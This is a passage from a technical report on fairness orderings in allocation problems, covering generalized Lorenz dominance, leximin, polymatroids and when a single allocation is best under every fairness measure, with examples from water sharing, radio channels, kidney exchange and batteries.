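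Generalized Lorenz dominance is therefore the smallest preorder that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and the strict Pigou–Dalton principle. Any preorder that satisfies these axioms must rank each vector on the route at least as high as the one before it, so by transitivity it must rank the final vector at least as high as the first. Generalized Lorenz dominance itself satisfies all three axioms and ranks only pairs connected by such a route. Golden and Perny (2009), in *Dominance de Lorenz itérée et recherche de solutions équitables en optimisation combinatoire*, call this result Chong's theorem.

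If we replace the Pigou–Dalton principle with Hammond equity, which ignores how much of a transfer gets lost, the smallest preorder is leximin. In the farmers' example, half of the water sent to C leaks away, so moving from (3, 1, 0) to (1.4, 1, 0.8) takes 1.6 units from A and gives C 0.8. Leximin ranks the new allocation higher. Lorenz dominance does not rank the two, because P₁ rises from 0 to 0.8 while the total falls from 4 to 3.2.

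The same happens with any leak, however small. If part of a transfer is lost, the total falls, so the new vector cannot dominate the old one. If the transfer also leaves the recipient no richer than the giver, the old vector cannot dominate the new one either, because leximin ranks the new one higher and never ranks a vector above one that dominates it.

Two planning problems in Perny and colleagues' paper show how much this matters. In each, a planner makes a series of yes-or-no choices that determine two people's rewards. In the first problem, every unit that one person gives up goes to the other. With three choices, the outcomes are (0, 7), (1, 6) and so on up to (7, 0). None of these eight Pareto-dominates another, but only (3, 4) and (4, 3) are Lorenz-undominated. In the second problem, each unit the worse-off person gains takes 2 units from the better-off person, as in the farmers'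 case. The outcomes include (0, 24), (1, 22), (2, 20) and (3, 18), and none Lorenz-dominates another. The number of outcomes in both problems doubles with each additional choice, but Lorenz dominance always leaves just two in the first problem, both with the same sorted vector, and eliminates none in the second.

### The axioms side by side

*Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* draws the parallel between the two families of orders. Each cell in the table below shows the smallest preorder that satisfies anonymity and the conditions for its row and column.

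| Further condition | Lossless transfers are improvements | Hammond transfers are improvements |
|---|---|---|
| None | Majorization | Leximin and antileximax both prefer x |
| More is better | Generalized Lorenz dominance | Leximin |
| Less is better | Weak submajorization, the order for burdens | Antileximax |

If we drop transfers altogether and keep anonymity and strong Pareto, the result is rank dominance, which requires x(k) ≥ y(k) for every k.

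A lossless transfer that leaves the recipient no richer than the giver is a special case of a Hammond transfer if, as in the paper, Hammond transfers may leave the two people equal. So each order in the middle column implies the one to its right. In either column, if x ranks above y in the first row, n − 1 transfers of that column's kind are enough to turn one sorted vector into the other.

Lorenz dominance requires gains and losses in utility to be comparable across people, while leximin requires only comparable levels. For example, (1, 3) majorizes (2, 2), so Lorenz dominance ranks (2, 2) higher. If we rescale everyone's utility by squaring it, the vectors become (4, 4) and (1, 9). Their totals are now 8 and 10, and Lorenz dominance no longer ranks them, but leximin still ranks the first higher.

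Leximin is complete even though it uses less information than the other two orders, because Hammond equity is a much stronger requirement and leaves no choice about how to weigh gains against losses. Together with anonymity and strong Pareto, Hammond equity implies completeness, so the proof doesn't have to assume it.

The paper notes that requiring leximin and antileximax to agree has a possible drawback, because this rule ignores people in the middle. It compares (1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9) with (1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 9). The rule ranks the first as more equal, although the third and fourth people are equal in the second. However, this example doesn't distinguish the rule from majorization. Majorization gives the same ranking, because the prefix sums of the first vector (1, 4, 8, 14, 21, 30) are never smaller than those of the second (1, 3, 8, 13, 21, 30). Frank and Murota's four-person example illustrates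 the drawback better, because the amounts in the middle prevent majorization from ranking the pair.

### Transfers of several goods

The Pareto and transfer principles are compatible when each person's position is a single number. *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) shows that the two can conflict when people hold several goods and have different preferences. The conflict can arise even if transfers may go only from someone who has at least as much of every good as the recipient, and more of at least one.

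Suppose, for example, that person 1 values a unit of the second good three times as much as a unit of the first, and that person 2's preferences are the reverse. Each bundle below lists the amounts of the first and second goods.

| Stage | Person 1's bundle | Person 2's bundle | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (12, 2) | (4, 0) | 18, 12 |
| Person 1 gives person 2 a unit of the second good | (12, 1) | (4, 1) | 15, 13 |
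| Both receive new bundles that they like equally well | (0, 5) | (2, 7) | 15, 13 |
| Person 2 gives person 1 a unit of the first good | (1, 5) | (1, 7) | 16, 10 |

Both gifts go from a person with more to a person with less, and the exchange of bundles between the two gifts leaves each person as well off as before. Yet both people end up worse off than they started. Therefore no transitive ranking can count both gifts as improvements, treat the exchange as neutral and also satisfy the Pareto principle.

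The conflict disappears if the planner applies the transfer principle to utilities instead of bundles. The first gift lowers person 1's utility by three units and raises person 2's by only one, so it is a leaky transfer.

### Other complete orders that respect Lorenz dominance

Leximin is only one way to complete the generalized Lorenz order. A complete order respects Lorenz dominance if it ranks x strictly above y whenever x strictly dominates y, and ties them whenever their sorted vectors are the same. Nash welfare does this when all amounts are positive, as does every member of the Atkinson family with r > 0. When some amounts are zero, Nash welfare can fail to respect dominance. For example, it is 0 for both (0, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 2), although the second strictly dominates the first.

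Ordered weighted averages also respect Lorenz dominance if their weights are positive and strictly decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off. Such an average is a weighted sum of prefix sums, which *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) calls Lorenz components. These weights give every prefix sum a positive coefficient, so increasing one without decreasing another raises the average. The plain sum and the minimum never contradict Lorenz dominance, but they can tie when one vector strictly dominates the other.

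These orders can still make very different choices:

| Complete order | Best allocation for the farmers | Choice between (1, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Nash welfare | (1.5, 1, 0.75) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Weighted average with weights 4, 2, 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Weighted average with weights 1.8, 1.5, 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 3) |

The farmers' column depends on how large a leak each order allows. Under Nash welfare, a small transfer to someone who has half as much as the giver is an improvement if more than half of it arrives. Half of the water sent to C arrives, so sending more raises Nash welfare until A has only twice as much as C. A higher r lowers the fraction that must arrive, and under leximin any positive fraction is enough.

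For weighted averages, the threshold depends on ranks instead of amounts. With weights 4, 2 and 1, a transfer from the richest person to the poorest is an improvement if more than a quarter arrives. With weights 1.8, 1.5 and 1, more than 5/9 must arrive, so sending water to C is never worthwhile. Lorenz dominance ranks the new vector higher only if nothing is lost, because otherwise some of these orders would rank it lower.

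Further axioms can narrow the choice of rule, but several rules usually remain. Sakamoto replaces separability with a rank-based version and combines it with strong Pareto, anonymity and the Pigou–Dalton principle. When welfare is fully comparable between people, the rules that satisfy these axioms include leximin, rank-dependent forms of utilitarianism, and lexicographic combinations of the two.

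The disagreement disappears when a Lorenz-dominant allocation exists. Any order that respects Lorenz dominance then ranks that allocation at least as high as every other feasible allocation, and strictly higher than those with a different sorted vector. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) proves this for sums of strictly concave functions. In *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020) conclude by the same reasoning that the Lorenz-dominant allocations in their setting also maximize Nash welfare.

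### Repeating the Lorenz construction

Golden and Perny try to rank the pairs of allocations that Lorenz dominance leaves unranked, without choosing a welfare function. They represent each allocation as a vector of costs and form a new vector containing the largest cost, the sum of the two largest, and so on. If neither new vector is at least as low as the other in every entry, they treat the entries of both as costs and repeat the construction. They call the limit of this process infinite-order Lorenz dominance.

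Two people can have costs (5, 0) or (4, 2). The first round of sums gives (5, 5) and (4, 6), and neither is lower in both entries. The second round adds up each pair's entries, starting from the larger, and gives (5, 10) and (6, 10), so (5, 0) is better. A rule that minimizes the largest cost would choose (4, 2).

To see where the process leads, write a for the larger cost and b for the smaller one. Successive rounds give

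(a, a + b), (a + b, 2a + b), (2a + b, 3a + 2b), (3a + 2b, 5a + 3b), ...

The coefficients are Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio of a's coefficient to b's approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. In the limit, the process therefore ranks vectors by the ordered weighted average 1.618a + b, with lower values better.

For n people, Golden and Perny show that the weight on the k-th largest cost is proportional to

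sin((n + 1 − k)π/(2n + 1)).

The weights for three people are about 0.97, 0.78 and 0.43. They are positive and strictly decreasing, so the limit respects Lorenz dominance for costs, but it does not give absolute priority to the person with the largest cost. In Golden and Perny's four-person example, it ranks (3, 3, 3, 0) above (3, 2, 3, 2) because their weighted costs are about 7.48 and 7.52. Antileximax ranks them the other way, because the third-largest cost is 3 in the first allocation and 2 in the second.

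Fixed weights also make the limit practical to optimize. Golden and Perny expressed it as a mixed-integer linear program and solved a paper-assignment problem with 1,000 agents in 220 seconds.

For goods, the corresponding construction does lead to leximin. The first round of prefix sums gives (1, 2, 6) for (1, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 6) for (0, 3, 3). The second round gives (1, 3, 9) and (0, 3, 9), so (1, 1, 4) now dominates.

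Goods and costs differ because of where each round starts. For costs, the largest sum is the total, so the next round starts with a number that includes everyone. For goods, the smallest prefix sum is always the worst-off person's amount, so every round starts with that person again. After m rounds, the first three entries are

x(1), m x(1) + x(2), and m(m + 1)/2 × x(1) + m x(2) + x(3).

As the number of rounds m grows, the first difference between two sorted vectors eventually outweighs all later differences in every entry of the repeated prefix sums. This can take many rounds. For example, leximin ranks (1, 1, 4) above (0.9, 3, 3), but comparing the repeated prefix sums gives the same ranking only from the 39th round on.

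### What each order compares

The table lists what each order can rank and what follows when it ranks x at least as high as y.

| Order | Pairs it can rank | What it ignores | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | Those where nobody has less in one vector than in the other | How equal the amounts are | Generalized Lorenz dominance and leximin preference |
| Majorization | Those with equal totals and prefix sums that do not cross | Who holds which amount | Generalized Lorenz dominance, leximin preference and antileximax preference |
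| Relative Lorenz dominance | Those with Lorenz curves that do not cross | Who holds which share, and the size of the total | Generalized Lorenz dominance if x's total is at least as large |
| Generalized Lorenz dominance | Those with prefix sums that do not cross | Who holds which amount | Leximin preference, and at least as high a value of every canonical function |
| Leximin | All | Who holds which amount, and the sizes of gains and losses | At least as large a minimum |

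## When is one allocation best under every order?

If a Lorenz-dominant allocation exists, a planner does not have to choose between the orders. A feasible allocation x is Lorenz-dominant if P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k and every feasible y. Each of its prefix sums equals the best prefix sum P*_k, so no other feasible allocation gives more to the worst-off person, to the two worst-off together, or to any larger group of the worst-off.

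The farmers have no such allocation, because half of the water sent to C leaks away. Suppose someone repairs the leak, so that A and C can share the first well's 3 units in any way. The allocation (1.5, 1, 1.5) then has prefix sums of 1, 2.5 and 4. No other allocation has a larger prefix sum at any position, because B can get at most 1, the poorer of A and C can get at most 1.5, and the wells yield only 4 units.

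### What a Lorenz-dominant allocation achieves

A Lorenz-dominant allocation maximizes every canonical welfare function, including the sum, the minimum and the geometric mean. This follows from the proof of the theorem for unequal totals, because neither the gift nor the transfers used there can lower a canonical function. Conversely, an allocation that maximizes every canonical function must be Lorenz-dominant, because every prefix sum is a canonical function.

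A Lorenz-dominant allocation x also leaves as few people as possible with nothing. If a feasible y leaves only j people with nothing, then P_(j+1)(x) ≥ P_(j+1)(y) > 0, so x leaves at most j people with nothing. This matters when there are fewer items than people, because Nash welfare is then 0 for every allocation. Many authors therefore first maximize the number of people who get something and then the product of their amounts, and a Lorenz-dominant allocation does both.

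The relative Lorenz order and the Gini coefficient are exceptions, because they do not depend on the size of the total. Both rank (1, 1, 1) above (1.5, 1, 1.5), although A and C both get less. Among allocations with the largest possible total, however, the Lorenz-dominant one has the highest Lorenz curve and the lowest Gini coefficient.

A convex feasible set has at most one Lorenz-dominant allocation. Two different ones would have the same sorted vector, so their average would have a higher sum of square roots than either. This is impossible because a Lorenz-dominant allocation maximizes that sum.

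The previous section's test for a Lorenz-dominant allocation compares the prefix sums of a leximin optimum with the largest possible ones. Often the total alone shows that the optimum fails the test, as with the farmers' original allocation of (1, 1, 1), which delivers 3 units when 4 are possible.

### Caps on groups

There is a large class of feasible sets in which the leximin allocation always passes this test. Suppose a main pipe carries 6 units of water from a reservoir. A branch pipe with a capacity of 3 serves persons 1 and 2, and person 3 draws directly from the main. The feasible allocations are the non-negative ones with

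x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 6.

Write f(S) for the cap on the total that a group S can receive, and x(S) for the total that it does receive. The two pipes determine the caps for all seven groups:

| Group | Cap f(S) | Cap per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 |

A polymatroid is the set of all non-negative allocations with x(S) ≤ f(S) for every group S, where f satisfies three conditions. The cap of the empty group is 0, adding people never lowers a cap, and f is submodular:

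f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) for all groups S and T.

Submodularity is a form of diminishing returns in which adding a person to a group raises the cap by no more than adding the same person to any smaller group inside it. In the example, adding person 2 raises the cap by 3 when the group is empty, but by 0 when it already contains person 1.

The farmers' original feasible set is not a polymatroid, because caps on group totals cannot represent a leak. A can get at most 3 units, C at most 1.5, and the two together at most 3. Giving each of them 1.5 satisfies all these caps but takes 4.5 units from a well that yields 3.

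### Raising everyone's share until a cap binds

In a polymatroid, a simple procedure finds the Lorenz-dominant allocation:

1. Raise everyone's share at the same rate until some group reaches its cap.
2. Freeze the shares of everyone in that group.
3. Keep raising the other shares at the same rate until another cap binds, and repeat until everyone's share is frozen.

The first group to reach its cap is the one with the smallest cap per person. In the example, persons 1 and 2 reach theirs at 1.5 units each. Person 3's share then rises until the total reaches 6, which gives

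(1.5, 1.5, 3).

Shum and Sung (2006) give this procedure as a recursive algorithm in *On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel*. After freezing a group F, they replace the cap on each remaining group S with f(S ∪ F) − f(F), the amount F leaves for S, and start again with the people who are left.

With 20 people there are over a million groups, but the procedure does not have to check each one. It can compare caps per person by minimizing f(S) − λ|S| for different values of λ, where |S| is the number of people in S. This function is submodular, so known algorithms can minimize it in polynomial time. Another method is to choose the allocation with the smallest sum of squares among those with the largest total. This works because the Lorenz-dominant allocation is best for every concave function, so optimizing one strictly concave function is enough to find it.

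### Why the procedure works

Let F_j be the set of people whose shares are frozen by the end of round j, and let λ_j be the share that the people frozen in round j receive. By the choice of group,

λ_j |S| ≤ f(F_(j−1) ∪ S) − f(F_(j−1))

for every group S of people whose shares were not yet frozen, with equality for the group that the round freezes.

We first prove that the final allocation respects every cap. For any group S, let S_j be its members frozen in round j. Together they receive λ_j |S_j|, which is at most the amount by which they raise the cap when they join F_(j−1). By diminishing returns, they raise the cap by at least as much when they join only the members of S frozen earlier. These latter increases sum to f(S) over all rounds, so x(S) ≤ f(S).

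The shares also never fall from one round to the next. If λ_2 were smaller than λ_1, the people frozen in the first two rounds would together have a cap per person below λ_1, and the first round would have frozen a different group. The same argument applies to later rounds. So the people in F_j are the worst-off, and if there are m of them, P_m(x) = x(F_j) = f(F_j).

For any other feasible allocation y,

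P_m(y) ≤ y(F_j) ≤ f(F_j) = P_m(x),

because P_m(y) is the smallest total that any m people hold in y. This proves that the prefix sum of x is as large as possible at the end of each round.

The inequality P_k(y) ≤ P_k(x) also holds for every k between two rounds. Everyone frozen in the same round has the same share, so the graph of P_k(x) against k is a straight line between the two rounds. The slope of the graph for y never decreases as k increases, because each additional person has at least as much as the one before. The graph for y therefore lies on or below the chord between its endpoints. Those endpoints are no higher than the endpoints for x, so the chord lies on or below the line for x, and so does the graph for y.

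In the example, the first round fixes P₂ at 3. The poorest person in any allocation has at most half of P₂, so P₁ cannot exceed 1.5.

Diminishing returns are needed only to show that the final allocation is feasible. Without them, the procedure can break a cap. Suppose that three people send data over two links with a capacity of 1 each. Person 1 uses the first link, person 3 uses the second, and person 2 needs both, so that

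x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

The first two people have a cap of 1 and all three have a cap of 2. If the procedure freezes the first two at 0.5, it gives person 3 the remaining 1 unit, which overloads the second link. The leximin allocation (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) totals 1.5, but (1, 0, 1) totals 2, so no allocation is Lorenz-dominant.

### Networks, radio channels and coalitions

Lossless flows from a single source always form a polymatroid. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a network can deliver the amounts x if and only if no group receives more than the capacity of the smallest cut between it and the source. These cut capacities are submodular. Let U be the part of the network beyond the smallest cut for a group S, and V the part beyond the smallest cut for a group T. The capacity of the pipes into U ∪ V plus that of the pipes into U ∩ V is at most the capacity of the pipes into U plus that of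 the pipes into V. Arthur Veinott published work on least-majorized network flows in 1971, and Nimrod Megiddo studied lexicographically optimal flows in 1974.

Shum and Sung's application is to several transmitters that send to one receiver. If N is the power of the noise and P_S is the combined power of the transmitters in group S, the group can send at most

½ log₂(1 + P_S/N)

bits per use of the channel. The logarithm is concave, so each additional transmitter raises the cap by less when it joins a stronger group. Any concave, increasing function of a group's combined size gives submodular caps in this way, if it is 0 at 0.

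Suppose one transmitter has 3 times the power of the noise and another has 60 times. The caps are 1 bit for the weaker one, about 2.97 for the stronger one and 3 for both together. The procedure freezes the weaker one at 1 and gives the other 2. If the same total power were divided equally, each would get 1.5. Shum and Sung proved that if one list of powers majorizes another, the fair rates from the first majorize those from the second, and the total rate is the same. When a single transmitter sends to several receivers, the achievable rates no longer have this structure, and different allocations can maximize the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare.

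The same mathematics appears in cooperative game theory, with guaranteed minimums in place of caps. Each coalition S can secure an amount v(S) on its own, and the core is the set of ways to divide the total that give every coalition at least that much. In the core, S can therefore get at most what remains after everyone else receives the minimum guaranteed to them as a group. These caps are submodular if the game is convex, meaning that people add more when they join larger coalitions.

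In 1989 Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray showed that the core of a convex game contains an allocation that Lorenz-dominates every other allocation in the core. Suppose three people together can produce 6 units. Person 3 can secure 3 units alone or with one partner, and persons 1 and 2 can secure nothing without person 3. Persons 1 and 2 can then get at most 3 units between them, so the most equal allocation in the core is again (1.5, 1.5, 3).

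Some problems have both caps and minimums for groups. If the caps and minimums fit together suitably, the feasible set is a generalized polymatroid. Arie Tamir proved in 1995 that every bounded generalized polymatroid has a best allocation for goods and a best allocation for burdens. These two allocations are usually different. Suppose person 1 must receive between 1 and 4 units, person 2 between 0 and 2, and both together between 2 and 5. If the units are goods, (3, 2) is best. If they are burdens, (1, 1) is best.

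### Matching without losing matches

Kidney exchange has the same structure if only two-way swaps are allowed. The cap f(S), the largest number of pairs in S that can take part at once, is submodular. The Lorenz-dominant lottery has the largest possible total, so every outcome it can produce includes as many transplants as possible. According to Chang and colleagues, Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proved that the leximin lottery is Lorenz-dominant among lotteries over the largest sets of swaps. Their work built on a result by Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin for the case in which participants fall into two groups and each match joins one member of each.

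Suppose pairs 1, 2 and 3 can swap only with pair 6, while pairs 4 and 5 can swap with pair 6 or pair 7. At most two swaps are possible. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 compete for one partner, so the procedure freezes their chances at 1/3 each. Pairs 4 and 5 then have a chance of 1/2 each, and pairs 6 and 7 always take part. The planner can achieve these chances by swapping pair 6 with one of pairs 1, 2 and 3, chosen at random, and pair 7 with one of pairs 4 and 5, also chosen at random.

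Choosing uniformly among all eight ways to carry out two swaps would be less equal. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 each take part in only two of the eight, so their chances would fall to 1/4, while those of pairs 4 and 5 would rise to 5/8.

A hospital may also want to give weight to urgency or to the chance that a transplant succeeds. Chang and colleagues show that a Lorenz-dominant lottery still exists when the lottery is restricted to the largest sets of two-way swaps with the highest total weight. With three-way exchanges, such a lottery may not exist, as the next section explains.

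Chang and colleagues also write that all concave fairness functions agree if every acceptable set of exchanges has the same size. Their lemma also requires the caps to be submodular, and the claim can fail without this. Suppose a hospital can carry out only one swap, between pairs 1 and 5, pairs 2 and 5, or pairs 3 and 4. Every option gives two people a transplant.

| Rule | Chances of the three swaps | Chances of pairs 1 to 5 | Prefix sums |
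|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.33, 2 |
| Nash welfare | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6, 1, 1.4, 2 |

The prefix sums cross, so no lottery is Lorenz-dominant. The caps violate diminishing returns because pairs 3 and 4 can only take part together. Adding pair 4 to pair 1 alone leaves the cap at 1, but adding it to pairs 1 and 3 raises the cap from 1 to 2.

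Matching people to jobs can also raise questions of fairness between groups, such as migrants from different countries. In *The Price of Fairness in Bipartite Matching*, Castera, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2024) let x_i be the number of people from group i who get a job. They prove that the feasible vectors form a polymatroid if fractional matches are allowed. A leximin allocation between the groups therefore fills as many jobs as possible.

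Requiring exact equality can, however, reduce the total number of jobs filled. Castera and colleagues also consider a rule under which every group must fill the same fraction of the jobs it could fill without competition. Suppose groups 1 and 2 compete for a single job, while 100 other jobs are open only to group 3, which has 100 members. Groups 1 and 2 can each get half a job on average, so group 3 can fill only 50 jobs under this rule. The total is 51, compared with 101 under leximin, where the allocation is (0.5, 0.5, 100). With K ≥ 2 groups, the rule can reduce the total by a factor of up to K − 1, so with two groups there is no reduction.

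### Indivisible items

When items cannot be divided, the Lorenz-dominant allocation may not be unique. If the reservoir delivers water only in whole units, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) are both Lorenz-dominant. Sorted from smallest to largest, both have prefix sums 1, 3 and 6. Persons 1 and 2 can receive at most 3 units between them, so the poorer of the two gets at most 1.

Frank and Murota studied this whole-number case. If the caps are whole numbers, a planner can start from any allocation with the largest total and repeatedly move one unit from one person to another who has at least 2 fewer, whenever the caps allow it. Each transfer across a gap of d lowers the sum of squares by 2(d − 1), which is at least 2, so the process must end. When no such transfer remains, the allocation is Lorenz-dominant.

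The items may also differ from each other, as long as people's preferences are simple enough. Babaioff and colleagues give the example of students who want to work as many shifts as possible as museum guides and don't care which ones, apart from restrictions such as not working on weekends. An additional shift is worth either 0 or 1 to a student, and that value never rises as the student gets more shifts. Such valuations are called matroid-rank valuations. Suppose students 1 and 2 can work only the three morning shifts, while student 3 can work any of six shifts. The possible utilities are the same as for water in whole units.

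For a group of students, the cap is the largest total utility the group could get if nobody else wanted shifts. Babaioff and colleagues prove that these caps are submodular and use Dutta and Ray's theorem to show that a Lorenz-dominant allocation always exists. In *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations* (2020), Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues independently found that the leximin allocations are exactly those that maximize Nash welfare. Among allocations with the largest total utility, they are also exactly the ones that minimize any given symmetric, strictly convex function of the utilities, such as the sum of squares.

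A planner still has to choose among the Lorenz-dominant allocations, and some ways of choosing can reward lying. Suppose two items are available and three people want both. If ties go to people who ask for only one item, someone can gain by pretending not to want the other. Babaioff and colleagues break ties with a priority order that does not depend on what people report, and prove that nobody can then gain by lying. If the planner draws the priority order at random, nobody would prefer another person's lottery to their own.

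One person may still envy another after the draw, for instance when two people want a single item. Goko, Igarashi and colleagues show in *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* (2021) that small payments can remove this envy. With n people, the payments need to total at most n − 1 units of money, and nobody needs to receive more than the value of one item. Their method also makes it optimal for everyone to report their preferences honestly.

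A Lorenz-dominant allocation can fail other standards of fairness, such as the maximin share, which is what a person could guarantee by dividing the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. In some problems with matroid-rank valuations, every Lorenz-dominant allocation gives someone less than this share, though Babaioff and colleagues prove that everyone gets at least half of it. The maximin share depends on how a person values bundles that others receive, while the orders in this report depend only on the final utilities.

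Small differences in value can also mean that no allocation is Lorenz-dominant. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two items, which one person values at 1 + ε each and another at 1 each. When ε is 0, giving each person one item is Lorenz-dominant. When ε is 0.01, giving each person one item yields a total of 2.01, while giving both to the first person yields 2.02 but leaves the second with nothing. No allocation then has both the largest minimum and the largest total, so none is best under every order, but one item each comes within about 0.5% of the largest total.

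Benabbou and colleagues show that leximin and Nash welfare no longer coincide if a useful item is worth more to some people than to others. Suppose two people share four identical items, each worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second. Leximin gives the first person three items and the second person one, so both have a utility of 3. Nash welfare gives them two items each, for utilities of 2 and 6. Moving an item from the second person to the first loses two thirds of its value, as a leaky transfer would.

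This result extends partly to chores, which are items with negative value. In *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular*, each additional item is worth −1, 0 or a positive whole number c to whoever receives it, and its value can fall as the person gets more items. Leximin allocations are Lorenz-dominant if the order in which a person receives a bundle's items never changes how many of them add −1, 0 or c. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for this case, but shows that finding a leximin allocation is NP-hard if c can be any positive fraction.

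### Other sets that have one

Sets that are not polymatroids can also contain a Lorenz-dominant allocation. If every feasible allocation has the same total and equal shares are feasible, equal shares are Lorenz-dominant, whatever else the set contains. More generally, a Lorenz-dominant allocation stays Lorenz-dominant when other allocations are removed from the set, so a set that contains one can have almost any shape.

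A convex, closed and bounded set also always has a Lorenz-dominant allocation if it is symmetric, meaning that any reordering of a feasible allocation is also feasible. The average of all the reorderings gives everyone an equal share of the same total, and it is feasible because the set is convex. Equal shares of the largest total are therefore feasible and dominate every other allocation. For example, if two people can have any non-negative amounts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the best allocation is about (0.71, 0.71). This set is a quarter disc, and no finite list of group caps can describe its curved boundary.

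But this agreement can depend on what people already have. Suppose that person 1 in the last example starts with 1 unit and person 2 starts with nothing, and that the planner cares about their final amounts. The total is highest if both receive 0.71, which leaves them with (1.71, 0.71). The minimum is highest if person 2 receives 1 and person 1 receives nothing, which leaves them with (1, 1), so no allocation maximizes both the total and the minimum.

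Polymatroids do not have this problem. If person 1 in the reservoir example already has 2 units, the planner can give out (0.5, 2.5, 3), making the final amounts (2.5, 2.5, 3). These dominate every other possible outcome.

### The converse

Schoot Uiterkamp proved that the only closed, bounded convex sets with a best allocation for every starting point are the base polyhedra of submodular caps. A base polyhedron consists of the allocations that respect all the caps and reach the largest total, f(everyone). Here the caps only have to be submodular, and some amounts may be negative.

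Write b for the list of starting amounts, so that x + b is the list of final amounts. There are two versions of the theorem:

- **Majorization.** For every b, some feasible x gives final amounts that are majorized by those of every other feasible allocation, if and only if the feasible set is a base polyhedron.
- **Generalized Lorenz dominance.** For every b, some feasible x gives final amounts that generalized-Lorenz-dominate all others, if and only if the feasible set respects a list of submodular caps and contains the whole base polyhedron for those caps.

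Polymatroids meet the condition in the second version. So do many other sets, because it doesn't matter which allocations with smaller totals are feasible.

The proof that the caps must be submodular uses very unequal starting points. For any order of the people, the starting amounts can be set so far apart that no feasible allocation changes who is poorer than whom. The prefix sums of the final amounts are then the totals of fixed groups: the first person, the first two people, and so on. A Lorenz-dominant allocation must give each of these groups the largest total it can get. In the reservoir example, if the starting amounts are 0, 100 and 200, the best allocation is (3, 0, 3).

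Now let f(S) be the largest total that group S can get in the feasible set. For any two groups S and T, choose an order that puts the people in both groups first, followed by the people in only one of them. The best allocation x for this order gives both S ∩ T and S ∪ T as much as possible, so

f(S) + f(T) ≥ x(S) + x(T) = x(S ∪ T) + x(S ∩ T) = f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T).

This property is submodularity. The best allocations for the different orders include all the corners of the base polyhedron. Since the feasible set is convex, it contains the whole base polyhedron, and the two sets are equal if the total is fixed.

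Base polyhedra also have a best allocation when people live in households of different sizes. Suppose household i has a_i members who share its amount equally, and a planner sums φ over all the members. In earlier work, Schoot Uiterkamp, Marco Gerards and Johann Hurink showed that for any household sizes and starting amounts, one allocation is best for every concave φ. If the second recipient in the reservoir example is a household of two, the best allocation is (1, 2, 3), which gives 1 unit to each of the three people on the branch pipe. Schoot Uiterkamp's paper leaves open whether a similar converse holds when household sizes vary but starting amounts do not.

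Dutta and Ray found that a game can have a most equal allocation in its core without being convex. Schoot Uiterkamp showed that a game is convex exactly when its core still has a most equal allocation whatever fixed amounts we add to individual people's contributions and whatever positive number we multiply all values by.

Starting amounts matter in practice when a planner adds to an existing load. One of Schoot Uiterkamp's applications is a battery that smooths a neighbourhood's demand for electricity. Suppose demand in three successive hours is 1, 5 and 3 units, and the battery can store 1 unit. Charging it in the first hour and using it in the second changes the load on the grid to (2, 4, 3). If the battery loses no energy and must be empty at the end, this schedule minimizes the peak load, the sum of squares and every other symmetric convex cost.

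Schoot Uiterkamp points out that battery losses can destroy this structure, but leaves open whether the goals that matter to grid operators would then conflict. They can conflict, for example, when the battery returns only half of the energy it takes in. Charging 1 unit then changes the load to (2, 4.5, 3), which lowers the peak from 5 to 4.5 but raises the total energy drawn from the grid from 9 to 9.5.

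Schoot Uiterkamp thinks the converse explains why most practical problems have no allocation that is best for every objective. That claim goes further than the theorem. For a set outside the class, the theorem guarantees a conflict for at least one list of starting amounts, which need not be the one a planner faces. A planner who knows the starting amounts can check the leximin allocation's prefix sums. The theorem matters more for a planner who has to promise that one allocation will be best for every objective before knowing what people already have.

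## What is lost by optimizing a single fairness measure?

When no feasible allocation is Lorenz-dominant, a planner who optimizes one fairness measure gives up some value on others, and the loss can range from slight to total.

### Four patients and a range of lotteries

In the kidney exchange with four patient-donor pairs, the chances are (1 − p, 1, p, p), where p is the probability of the three-way ring. On average, 2 + p patients receive a kidney. Chang and colleagues use this example to show how the measures separate:

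| Measure | Best p | Chances of pairs 1 to 4 | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin, Gini coefficient | 1/2 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Nash welfare | 2/3 | 0.33, 1, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 1, 1.67, 2.67 |
| Sum | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

Raising p above 1/2 helps pairs 3 and 4 but hurts pair 1, so the prefix sums cross. Every p between 1/2 and 1 is best under some member of the Atkinson family. With inequality aversion r, the gain to pairs 3 and 4 from a small increase in p balances the loss to pair 1 when p/(1 − p) = 2^(1/r). The odds in favour of the ring are 4 to 1 for r = 1/2, 2 to 1 for r = 1 and about 1.4 to 1 for r = 2. A planner therefore needs to know which r is right to identify the right lottery.

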